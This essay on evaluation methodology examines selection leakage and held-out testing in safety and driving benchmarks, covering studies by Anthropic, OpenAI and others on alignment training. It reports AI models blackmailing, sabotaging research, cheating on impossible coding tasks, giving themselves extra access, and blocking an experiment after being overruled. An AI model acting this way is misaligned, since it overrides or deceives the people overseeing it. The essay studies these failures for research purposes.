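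Safety suites usually have many criteria too. An evaluator wants separate results for each kind of harm, plus a measure of excessive refusal, and improving one score often worsens another. Fail2Drive has 17 scenario classes and two measures. Allouah and Duchi's theorem does not give constants precise enough to show whether 17 classes count as many. Still, a developer who checks every category after every change gets feedback much closer to the theorem's Pareto condition than to a single score. Repeated testing is more likely to be harmless when a team runs a few candidates through a large test and looks only at the total.

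A company that must pass a safety test before a release also has a reason to keep changing the model until it passes, and it may see the test transcripts as well as the scores. Suppose that a model fails on 1% of all cases and that a test of 1,000 items finds ten failures. The developers read the ten transcripts, train the model on corrected versions, and test again on the same 1,000 items. The model now passes all of them. If the training fixed the general fault, a new sample of 1,000 would contain few failures or none. If it fixed only those ten cases, a new sample would contain about ten failures again. After a single round of reuse, the developers can't tell from the perfect score on the old sample which of these happened.

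## Choosing a method by its result on the held-out condition

Selection leakage means choosing a model, method or setting because of its results on the held-out condition. It breaks the fourth premise of a transfer claim even if every test sample is new. For example, a developer may pick an agent that happens to suit the held-out town. If that town has no roundabouts, an agent that handles them badly can still do well on both old and new routes there, and its weakness will appear only in a town that has them.

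One can think of a score on a held-out condition as a sum:

score = average over all conditions + fit to this condition + luck with this sample

A claim that safety behavior transfers is about a method's average performance across conditions. Choosing a method by its result on one held-out condition favors methods that happen to suit that condition, which inflates the chosen method's score relative to that average. This selection leakage persists on fresh data from the same condition and disappears only when the method is tested in other conditions. Overfitting to a sample is easier to detect because it inflates the score through chance, and that gain disappears on fresh data from the same condition.

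### Ten equally safe recipes

Suppose a company compares ten training recipes for its driving agent. Each recipe produces an agent that handles 80% of situations safely on average across towns. In any one town, the ten rates vary independently around 80%, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. The company tests all ten in one held-out town and picks the best. The highest of ten such draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected rate in that town is 80 + 1.54 × 5 = 87.7%. If the company reported the winner's rate in that town as its average across towns, it would overstate the agent's safety by 7.7 points on average, even with unlimited test data from that town.

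With a realistic sample of 1,000 situations per recipe, the winning recipe's expected score is 87.9%. It would score about 87.5% on 1,000 fresh situations from the same town, which would look like a successful replication, but its expected score in a new town is 80%.

Testing in more towns reduces the bias, but slowly. If the company picks the recipe with the best average over five towns, the standard deviation of that average is 5 ÷ √5 = 2.2 points, and the winner's score is too high by about 3.4 points. Getting that bias below 1 point would take 60 towns. The winner's score in a single town that played no part in the choice is unbiased, although it can easily be 5 points off in either direction.

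The 5 points measure how differently the recipes respond to a town. A town that is equally hard for all of them lowers every score but doesn't change the winner. Few benchmarks report a spread that leaves out this shared difficulty. *DGSAM* (2025) gives the average and standard deviation of each method's accuracy across test conditions, but the standard deviation includes the shared difficulty. Subtracting each condition's average over the methods before computing the standard deviation would remove it.

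Something similar seems to have happened in nuPlan, a driving simulator based on recorded traffic. In its reactive mode, a simple program called the Intelligent Driver Model controls the surrounding cars. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that won the nuPlan challenge, uses the same model to generate candidate paths. *nuPlan-R* (2025) used a learned model to control the surrounding cars instead, and the scores of the rule-based planners fell, as did the score of a hybrid planner whose rule-based corrections had helped it in the original simulator. The ranking of planners also changed, which suggests that the new traffic was not just harder and that some planners were suited to the old traffic in particular. Testing the planners in new scenarios with the old traffic model would not have revealed this.

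### What equal tuning did to published gains

Image-recognition researchers call this problem domain generalization. They train a classifier on several conditions, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and test it on another, such as sketches. By 2020 they had published more than thirty methods meant to outperform ordinary training on the test condition. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) pointed out that some papers did not explain how the settings were chosen, so the test condition may have been used to choose them.

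They built a testbed called DomainBed and compared ordinary training with eight alternatives on seven datasets. Each method got 20 random settings for every test condition. They ran the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks, and compared three ways of choosing among the settings:

| Basis for choosing the settings | Ordinary training | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the training conditions | 67.0% | 67.2% |
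| Each training condition in turn, after training on the others | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Images from the test condition ("oracle" selection) | 68.9% | 69.4% |

No alternative beat ordinary training by more than a point under any of these rules. With selection on the training conditions, ordinary training also beat the best published result on all four datasets they compared. But they used a larger network and more varied training images than most earlier work, and they acknowledge that the other methods might improve with the same techniques. Their result therefore shows that the published gains mostly disappeared when every method got the same treatment, but it doesn't prove that oracle selection had produced those gains.

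The oracle results measure selection leakage fairly cleanly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings on 20% of the test condition's images and computed the final score on the other 80%, so overfitting to those 20% cannot explain the 2-point advantage. For ordinary training, nearly all of the advantage came from two datasets. Accuracy rose by 6.5 points on Colored MNIST and 5.5 on Terra Incognita, but by an average of 0.4 on the other five.

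Leakage can also change the result of a comparison between methods. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose color predicts the label differently in each condition. Invariant risk minimization, a method designed to ignore unstable clues like color, scored 51.8% on this dataset when its settings were selected on the training conditions, about the same as ordinary training (52.0%). With oracle selection, which uses the held-out condition, it scored 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training. Good settings for the method existed, but the training conditions were not enough to identify them. A company that chose its safety training settings by looking at the held-out condition could not expect to find equally good ones for a condition it had never tested.

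Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to choose its settings, because the method is incomplete without that. They do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark, and they recommend that researchers who use it say so and limit their access to the test condition.

### Several test conditions at once

A researcher can follow DomainBed's rules and still leak information by narrowing the range of settings in advance to those known to work on the test condition. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, raise this problem and recommend testing each model on several conditions, since it is harder to find one choice of settings that suits them all. They measured leakage as the accuracy gained by oracle selection over selection on the training conditions, in percentage points:

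| Dataset and test conditions | One condition | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoors, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

In the example with ten recipes, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of towns, so it is 29% smaller with two towns than with one, and 42% smaller with three. The reductions here were 24% to 53% with two conditions and 35% to 79% with three, so the simple model is roughly right.

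This remedy is also partial because the NICO++ conditions are all photographs with different backgrounds or surroundings. A method could suit that whole family of conditions, and averaging over more backgrounds would not remove its advantage. In new rankings from Yu and colleagues, one method fell from third to eighth of ten and another rose from seventh to second. However, they changed the pretraining at the same time as the test protocol, so the new protocol may not be the cause.

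### Rules for choosing, tested on new data

Some recent papers still report results from oracle selection. *PEER pressure* (2025) followed earlier work in tuning its settings on the test condition, but also checked its results with other validation sets. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognizing human activities from sensor data, includes oracle results but describes them as invalid for benchmarking.

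A study of the same task on smartphones, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), shows how much a result can depend on which saved version of a model is tested. One model was 1.03 points below ordinary training when the researchers chose the version by its results on the training conditions, but 2.80 points above it with oracle selection. They interpret the difference as a gain that better selection rules could achieve. Some of it is probably luck, because the best score among many versions saved over 10,000 training steps is inflated for the same reason as the best score among ten recipes. DomainBed ruled out this kind of choice by testing only the final version of each model.

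If selection on the training conditions works imperfectly, a researcher could design a better selection rule, but could then fit it to the benchmarks. To guard against this, Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, developed one rule using the test results of all 64 candidate settings on two image benchmarks, then froze it before testing it on two further benchmarks with 14 test conditions. The rule keeps the 16 settings that do best on held-back images from the training conditions. It then leaves out each training condition in turn and picks the setting with the best average accuracy on the omitted conditions, after subtracting a penalty for variation between them.

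Compared with taking the best setting on held-back images, the rule gained 0.097 points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It did better in five conditions and worse in nine. In all 14, it had found a setting with a better robustness score on the training conditions, as designed, but that improvement mostly didn't carry over to the held-out condition. The effect ranged from a gain of 2.7 points at one wildlife-camera location to a loss of 4.3 in one car model's interior. Results from two benchmarks cannot rule out a modest average benefit. The gain on the development benchmarks had also been tiny, so there was no large advantage to lose.

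The rule won five times and lost three when it picked a setting ranked second to eighth on held-back images, but it lost all six times when it picked one ranked ninth to sixteenth. A shortlist of eight therefore looks better than one of 16, but Zaveri points out that this idea comes from the confirmation results, so testing it would require new benchmarks.

### Is evaluation on a new condition contradictory?

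Some researchers think the problem goes deeper than poor practice. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, argue that benchmarking domain generalization is contradictory. In outline:

1. A system generalizes to a new condition only if its developers had no information about that condition.
2. Nobody can measure how well a system does in a condition without testing it there.
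3. Testing a system in a condition produces information about the condition.
4. So once anyone has measured generalization to a condition, the condition is no longer new.

Under this strict definition, even a glance at the test images counts as leakage if it influences a setting. But leakage comes in degrees, and knowing that the test town is rainy helps developers much less than knowing which of ten agents does best there. Leakage also matters less if the training data already cover nearly everything the system will meet. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system trained on billions of people, which hardly needs to generalize to new faces.

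The need to test is hard to dispute. One could predict the result from other conditions, but the test exists to check such predictions.

The argument overlooks timing. If the developers fixed the agent, its settings and the rule for choosing them before the test, the result could not have influenced any of them, so it measures how that agent performs in a new condition. The result can influence the next agent, though, so the condition is no longer held out for that agent. The argument therefore shows that testing uses up held-out conditions, which is a serious practical problem but not a contradiction.

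This objection has more force against public benchmarks. A team may test its method on a well-known benchmark only once, but it probably built the method from ideas that researchers kept using because they did well on that benchmark. Mucsányi and colleagues consider this milder than repeated selection within a single paper. *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* (2020), their example of such repeated selection, compares ways of hiding features from a network during training. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, average accuracy in the held-out styles was 79.9% without the technique and 82.9% with the best variant. That variant was chosen by those same results, so its score is biased upward. But the variants ranked in the same order for paintings, cartoons and sketches, which would be an unlikely coincidence if they differed only in how well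 they fit individual styles.

Two of the textbook's proposed remedies do little against selection leakage. One is to publish only a ranking, but a developer can pick the winner from a ranking alone. The other, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention, is to add random noise to the scores. As in the Thresholdout algorithm, the noise limits overfitting to the sample, but it doesn't hide an agent's real advantage in one particular town. The textbook also recommends two better remedies, which are to replace the benchmark from time to time and to use it once per project.

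### Conditions chosen by a model's failures

Evaluators can also bias a result by choosing conditions that a current model fails or passes. Suppose two equally good planners each fail in 10% of scenarios, independently of each other. If the evaluator keeps only the scenarios where planner A failed, A scores 0% and B scores about 90%. Keeping only B's failures reverses the scores, and keeping only the scenarios that A passes gives A a perfect score.

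A widely used set of nuPlan scenarios has this problem. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, wanted to test rare, difficult situations. They ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenarios of each of 14 types and kept the 20 worst of each type. They then compared it on this set with their own learned planner, PlanTF, and concluded that PlanTF generalized better to rare cases. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) gives scores out of 100 for both:

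| Surrounding traffic | Scenarios | PDM-Closed | PlanTF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays its recorded movements | Random | 90.05 | 85.62 |
| Replays its recorded movements | Hard | 65.08 | 69.70 |
| Reacts to the car | Random | 91.63 | 79.58 |
| Reacts to the car | Hard | 75.19 | 61.61 |

With replayed traffic, PlanTF trails PDM-Closed by 4.4 points on random scenarios and leads it by 4.6 on hard ones. Some of that reversal would have occurred even if PlanTF were no better at rare situations, because the hard set consists of the scenarios where PDM-Closed scored worst. With reactive traffic, PDM-Closed stays well ahead on both sets, so the selection did not determine the outcome of every comparison. PDM-Closed may keep its lead there because Cheng and colleagues picked the hard scenarios using replayed traffic.

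A set like this also measures the reference model's particular weaknesses. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes. In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) added lane changes, continual replanning and a few other features to it, which raised its score on the hard set with reactive traffic from 75.19 to 80.53. They conclude that many of the "hard" scenarios are hard only for a planner that lacks these basic abilities.

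Other failures come from the test itself. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, examined 51 nuPlan scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60%. In 20, the simulation was at fault, for example because the car was off the road at the start, and in eight more the simulated traffic behaved dangerously. Another 13 were basic mistakes, such as getting stuck at a stop line. Only ten were collisions with pedestrians or during merges, and most of those partly reflected the simulator's limits. The researchers built 80 scenarios by hand instead, but they included 30 that require lane changes, partly because PDM-Closed could not make them.

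In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues studied the same bias in language models. They used each of 18 models in turn to remove the easy items from four test sets, then ranked all 18 on what remained. The filtered sets were harder for nearly every model, but the ranking depended on which model had done the filtering. All but the weakest models fell several places on the sets they had filtered themselves, and none rose. On the two test sets with individual human labels, filtering with stronger models also left more items on which people had disagreed. Combining several models as filters might reduce the unfairness to any one of them, but would not remove the disputed items. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a test's difficulty with a model that helped to build it.

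In safety testing, the same mistake can make a new model look safer than the old one when it isn't. Suppose a chatbot has a 10% chance of giving a harmful answer to each of 5,000 prompts. Evaluators try each prompt once and keep the 500 or so that produced harm. The next version behaves exactly like the old one, so it gives harmful answers to about 50 of those prompts, and the company reports a 90% reduction. Running the old version on them again would expose the error, because it would also fail on only about 50. But a second run won't help if the old version always fails on the same 500 prompts and the new one always fails on a different 500. The old version will fail on all 500 of the selected prompts again and the new one on far fewer, although both fail on 10% of the full set. A fair comparison needs prompts that the evaluators chose without looking at either version's answers.

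## Language models trained near the test and far from it

When a safety test exposes a failure, developers usually train the model to correct it. The training examples can closely resemble the test or have little in common with it. A better score is much stronger evidence of transfer when they have little in common, because the model had to apply the behavior in a new kind of situation. Three experiments from 2026, one at Anthropic and two at OpenAI, tested models under conditions that differed to varying degrees from their training data.

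### Synthetic honeypots and ethical advice

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train Claude Sonnet 4 to avoid the failures that Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment tests had exposed. Their main measure was the average rate of misbehavior across three honeypots, where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The rate was 22% before this training.

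The researchers first used training data that closely resembled the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, then trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the AI resisted the temptation. Although every example showed the right behavior, the rate fell only to 15%.

Next the researchers improved the responses by having the model write them with extra instructions to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned to reason this way unprompted. The best version of the instructions lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

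The third dataset was far from the test. In these conversations a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to act more widely without human approval. The AI has no goal of its own to protect and takes no action. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypots:

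| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior in the three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, ordinary safe responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, better-reasoned responses | 29 million | about 3% |
| Honeypots, better-reasoned responses | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on honeypots did not reduce misalignment on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, an audit that covers many more kinds of misbehavior. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on that assessment. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider training close to the test risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

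However, the researchers improved the advice and honeypot answers by different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance. As a last step in preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, training on the advice data left the rate at 19%, hardly better than no training, so the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The researchers would have to rewrite the honeypot answers in the same way and run the audit again to find out how much of the advantage came from distance.

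Released models fit the same pattern, though less closely. Anthropic trained only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on the synthetic honeypots. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models, but those models differ from it in many other ways. Anthropic withheld Haiku 4.5's results because the model recognized the test so often, which may be partly due to its training on thousands of similar scenarios.

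### Why the base models' training dates matter

Kutasov and colleagues point out that Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, the models they used for most experiments, finished pretraining before Anthropic published the Agentic Misalignment tests. Neither could have learned about the blackmail scenario from the paper, news stories or online discussion that followed.

This rules out derivative contamination from those sources for the models in the experiment, but not for newer ones. If the rate fell from 22% to 1% in a model pretrained a year later, a little training on ethics might only have led the model to apply what it already knew about this one famous case.

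The date also has no bearing on what the researchers knew. To generate the advice data, they first gave Claude a summary of the behavior that worried them, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. The resulting conversations look nothing like the honeypots, but the researchers aimed them at the failure the honeypots had exposed.

### Leaving a domain out of training

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used a much broader set of tests in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They generated conversations that call for one of 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, in one of 12 domains, such as health, law or engineering. In one, a user wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a VIP visit in 50 minutes, and a good answer avoids a rushed firmware update to the whole fleet. Each conversation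 came with criteria for a good response, and these criteria determined the reward in reinforcement learning.

They trained two models with the same amount of computation, one on OpenAI's standard mixture of tasks and the other on the same mixture with 5% of it replaced by these conversations. The second model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations built by other researchers and teams, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

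Some of the 53 evaluations concern subjects that the new conversations also cover, so the model could have learned those subjects instead of a general way of behaving. To rule this out, Jagadeesh and colleagues ran two experiments with domain exclusion, which means leaving a whole subject out of the training data under study and then testing across the boundary:

- **Health only.** All the conversations in the 5% were about health, and the tests were about other things. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly, and got significantly worse on one. It cheated less on coding tasks and deceived less in its reasoning.
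- **No health or science.** The 5% covered the ten other domains, and the tests were about physical and mental health. The gains were similar to those from the full dataset.

Each experiment addresses a weakness in the other. Health conversations often reward caution and honesty about uncertainty, so they might be unusually good training material, and the first experiment alone could not show that other domains would work. In the second experiment, one of the ten remaining domains might be close to the health tests, but this cannot explain why training on health alone reduced cheating in code in the first experiment.

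The exclusion applies only to the 5%. The standard mixture may well include ordinary health questions, since the paper describes its health conversations as similar to typical ones in reinforcement learning. Both models were trained on that mixture, so the comparison is still fair. But it tests whether beneficial behavior transfers to health without being rewarded there, not how a model behaves on a subject absent from its training.

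A more serious limit is that when a domain is left out of training, the model can still learn the tested behavior from other domains. Rewarding the model in a health conversation for admitting that it made up a citation trains honesty, which a test of deception in coding also measures. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and treat it as part of their hypothesis that a few general tendencies underlie many kinds of aligned behavior. A harder test would leave out a trait, for example by training on neither truthfulness nor any related trait and then measuring deception.

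They also checked whether the conversations themselves had caused the improvement by training another model on the same 5% but rewarding general helpfulness. This model improved significantly on none of ten representative evaluations, while the original reward had improved seven of them. The subject matter of the conversations was therefore not enough to produce the improvement without the original reward.

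Refusals are a larger concern than the headline result suggests. The new model refused in 23.9% of cases in the alignment tests, and the baseline in 13.2%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 tests measure the trained traits with conversations from the same generator as the training data, and the average gain on the other 13 is only 0.061. The gain is close to zero on the tests of scheming (+0.002) and of deception in the model's reasoning (−0.003), so refusals may explain much of the improvement on those two when all cases are counted.

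The gains were also smaller on realistic material. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations draw on data from real use of OpenAI's products. The model improved on 14 of these, but by an average of only 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 points on the other 37. Real conversations may leave less room for improvement, or the model may behave better when it recognizes a test.

### Documents about good and bad AIs

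In the experiments described so far, the model learned from examples of how to respond or from rewards for its own responses. A third approach is to train it on documents about how AIs behave. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested this approach with a model similar in size to o4-mini. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

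The researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 synthetic stories, news articles and papers in which an AI faces a choice and acts well. They trained a second copy on documents in which the AI acts badly, and a third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, but no safety training, which could have hidden the effect of the documents.

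The researchers tested the three copies at increasing distances from the documents:

| Test | Relation to the documents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about AI dilemmas | The generator had used these questions to make the documents | Good-AI copy best, bad-AI copy worst |
| Multiple-choice questions from an AI safety textbook | Same format, other source | Same order, smaller differences |
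| Seven chat tests | Different format and content | Good-AI and bad-AI copies similar on five; each better on one |
| Agentic tests of scheming and cheating | Model takes actions | No significant difference on average |

The first two tests belong to almost the same environment family as the training documents. The agentic tests gave no evidence that stories about good AIs make a model safer, but a developer who had run only the first two tests would have concluded that they do.

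The copy trained on bad behavior was the most useful control. It scored at least as well as the copy without documents on every chat test, and much better on two, including one that measured blackmail. OpenAI suggests that documents about AI alignment may help by drawing the model's attention to the subject, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic believe that their models failed because the safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, so in an unfamiliar setting the models fell back on what they had learned from web text, including science fiction, about how AIs behave. As evidence, they report that Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less in a sabotage scenario when the AI was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. They then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs.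 The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

Anthropic's comparison model was not trained on the documents, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from their message and how much from their subject. Training a third model on stories about badly behaved AIs would help separate the two. Models with better recall of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which is some evidence that the message mattered. However, the models trained on more documents could have improved on both measures for other reasons.

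The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to. Blackmail was the only chat test on which OpenAI's good-AI copy did better than its bad-AI copy, and Anthropic reports its largest gain from documents on the same test. Both companies used around 300 million tokens of text, but Anthropic's documents were more varied, and it followed them with some training in good behavior, which OpenAI deliberately left out. In Anthropic's experiments, the advantage from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

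Distance from the training data therefore does not predict whether training will work, though it does affect how much a good result can prove. Training on advice to users nearly eliminated the misbehavior even though that advice was far from the honeypots, whereas the effect of OpenAI's documents had mostly faded by the chat tests.

### Held out from training but not from development

All three teams kept their tests out of the training data, but they differed in how much test results influenced their choice of method.

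Kutasov and colleagues describe a standard process of looking for the cause of a failure, trying possible solutions, and iterating on those that generalize well to a held-out evaluation. They call trying many variants of a dataset one of the most important parts of the work. So although the advice data contained no honeypots, the team chose its final form partly on the basis of honeypot results, which is a form of selection leakage.

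Picking the best of several similar datasets probably inflates the result only a little, since it could not easily turn a true rate of 22% into a measured rate of 1%. The more likely problem is that the chosen dataset suits these three honeypots better than it suits other dilemmas. The broader audit is better evidence of whether it does, provided the audit's results did not also influence the choice.

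In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compares its approach to the usual division of data into three sets:

1. The test set consists of audits and of monitoring during training and real use. Developers do not train on these or iterate against them while working on a fix.
2. When the audits or monitoring reveal a problem, developers build a simple, fixed evaluation that recreates it. This is the validation set, and they try out fixes on it.
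3. The training data for the fix come from a third source that differs from both.

The honeypots were held out of training, but calling them "held out" is misleading when describing development, because they served as a validation set for the advice data.

Anthropic acknowledges that even audit results influence training indirectly, because developers fix the problems that audits find. After Mythos Preview took reckless actions in internal use, such as giving itself more access than it should have, developers built new training tasks to discourage this behavior. As an additional precaution, they did not check the tasks against any evaluation or try to imitate the internal settings where the problems had occurred.

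Keeping test material out of the training data also depends on filters that work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review, written by one of Anthropic's Claude models, of the company's August 2026 risk report. The review criticized the report for relying on a data-exclusion mechanism that had failed repeatedly, and noted that some evaluations had leaked into training data. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

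Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI do not describe any iteration against their 53 evaluations, but they were already familiar with some of them. Before building the training data, they examined how 13 OpenAI models had scored on 33 alignment evaluations, and the pattern in those scores motivated their approach. They drew their traits from well-known concerns in alignment research, such as dishonesty and power-seeking, and other researchers had built many of the evaluations to measure the same concerns. Jagadeesh also co-authored the March study on documents, which used several of the same tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not report how many versions of the traits or rewards they tried.

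"Independently constructed" therefore means that other people wrote the tests. This is valuable because the tests and the training data do not come from the same generator, but the developers may still have known what the tests measured. Even so, tuning a dataset to 53 evaluations at once would be hard, and the two domain exclusions would be an odd choice for anyone trying to maximize the score.

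The March study is the least vulnerable to selection leakage, since its main result is negative and researchers rarely choose a method because it fails. Its training documents also came from another team's published dataset, which OpenAI had not adapted to its own chat and agentic tests.

Developers can also build the separation into the experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. The agents were free to optimize for one set of safety benchmarks. The researchers then tested the best methods on a benchmark outside that set, in simulated conversations over several turns, and on larger models, and the improvements carried over. Readers can therefore judge the methods by these results instead of the scores the agents optimized.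 However, the agents also searched the research literature, so they could have found ideas that other researchers had developed using the held-out benchmark.

### Graders that had no part in training

Language models grade many safety tests and also help produce training data. If the same model does both, the system being trained can learn to write answers that this model scores highly. For example, a grader might give high marks to any answer that mentions ethics at length. The system would then learn to write long remarks about ethics, and its safety score would rise.

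A grader's errors can get into the training data. When Kutasov and colleagues selected honeypot responses with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary training, the results were even worse than with a language model prompted to look for misbehavior. They believe the preference model was poor at recognizing good behavior in such situations. If it had also scored the final test, it might have missed the failures it had helped to cause.

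*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) held out the grader as well as the tasks. The experiment used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the agent's tools. Two graders, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored thousands of recorded runs for safety and helpfulness. Plaut trained each agent to prefer the runs that one grader had scored higher, then had the other grader score the agent on 72 tasks not used in training. Safety still improved greatly, and 84% of the gain remained after further training for helpfulness alone. The agents had therefore learned behavior that both graders scored as safer.

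The design rules out the quirks of a single grader as an explanation for the result, but it doesn't test the other premises of a transfer claim. Both graders followed the same instructions and used the same written list of risks for each task, so a mistake in the instructions or the list would affect both graders. The 72 tasks were also a random half of one benchmark, which makes the split an ordinary hold-out.

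Jagadeesh and colleagues used a variety of graders in their tests, and physicians wrote the criteria for some of the health tests. The coding tasks depend even less on a grader's judgment, because they are impossible to solve honestly and any program that passes the automatic checks must have cheated. On these tasks, the health-only model scored 0.400 and the baseline 0.136, with higher scores meaning less cheating. This would be the most convincing single result in the paper, except that cheating changed little in a separate set of tests on how easily a monitor can catch misbehavior. In those tests, the model trained on all 12 domains cheated on 47.3% of impossible coding tasks, compared with 49.7% for the baseline.

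### New scenarios after the fix

A developer can also check a fix by having people search for new failures. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues did this in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026), after Claude models had stopped blackmailing people in the original tests. In one scenario, an AI agent works for a research team that plans to remove a model's ability to introspect. The agent has objected, and the project lead has overruled it.

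Claude Opus 4.5 had a 0% misbehavior rate on the original tests, but it blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs. Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20. The Claude models told the team what they had done. Of the 12 models tested, only Gemini 3.1 Pro (11 runs) and Kimi K2.6 (one run) interfered secretly.

These results show that a model can score perfectly on the original honeypots and still frequently take unauthorized action in a new one. They do not measure how well Anthropic's training transferred. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario by looking for failures, particularly in Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates for those two models are probably too high. They also had no version of Opus 4.5 without the new training to compare with, so that training may or may not have caused the Claude models' openness.

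Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, was more pessimistic. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment, not an experimental result. The team investigates incidents in which models misbehaved, so it sees more failures than successes, but it also sees how models act in real use, which the published experiments mostly do not cover.

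The judgment fits Kutasov and colleagues' findings, since most of their training on honeypots generalized poorly. Training on three million tokens of good advice reduced misbehavior in three honeypots and on one broader audit. Concluding that this training makes a model trustworthy in general would be harder to reconcile with the judgment and would go beyond the evidence. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful actions that their tests do not detect.

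## When a red-team finding counts as new

Red-teaming is a search for conditions in which a system fails. People do some of it by hand, as when Lynch and colleagues looked for new scenarios in which Claude models would misbehave, and programs do more of it by generating and testing thousands of attempts. A red team keeps searching until the system fails, so the number of failures it finds depends on its effort as well as on the system. To learn anything about transfer, an evaluator has to know how much each failure differs from those the developers had already seen.

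Suppose a red team finds that the driving agent does not brake for a child who runs out from between parked vans, and the engineers fix this. The team then reports three more failures. In one, the child wears a different coat and the vans are white. In another, a dog runs out from behind a hedge. In the third, a police officer signals the car to stop at a green light, but it drives on.

The child in a different coat is the same failure with new details, like a new wording of a known attack on a language model. The dog is a new member of a known family, because the agent again fails to allow for something it cannot see. The police officer belongs to a new family, because no amount of caution around hidden spaces would have helped. An agent that brakes for the child in the new coat has done more than memorize one drive. One that brakes for the dog has learned something about hidden road users,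 but neither result is much evidence of how an agent would respond to the police officer.

### Why a new wording proves little

Developers test many defenses for language models only on a random hold-out, the mildest of these tests. They collect examples of attacks from public datasets, train a filter on most of them and test it on the rest. The attacks are usually jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else.

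Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this matters. He trained simple classifiers to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using the internal activations of a small Llama model. The 105,000 prompts came from 17 datasets. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance:

| What was missing from training | AUC |
|---|---|
| Individual prompts, chosen at random | 0.996 |
| A whole dataset | 0.912 |
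| A whole category, such as all jailbreak datasets | about 0.88 |

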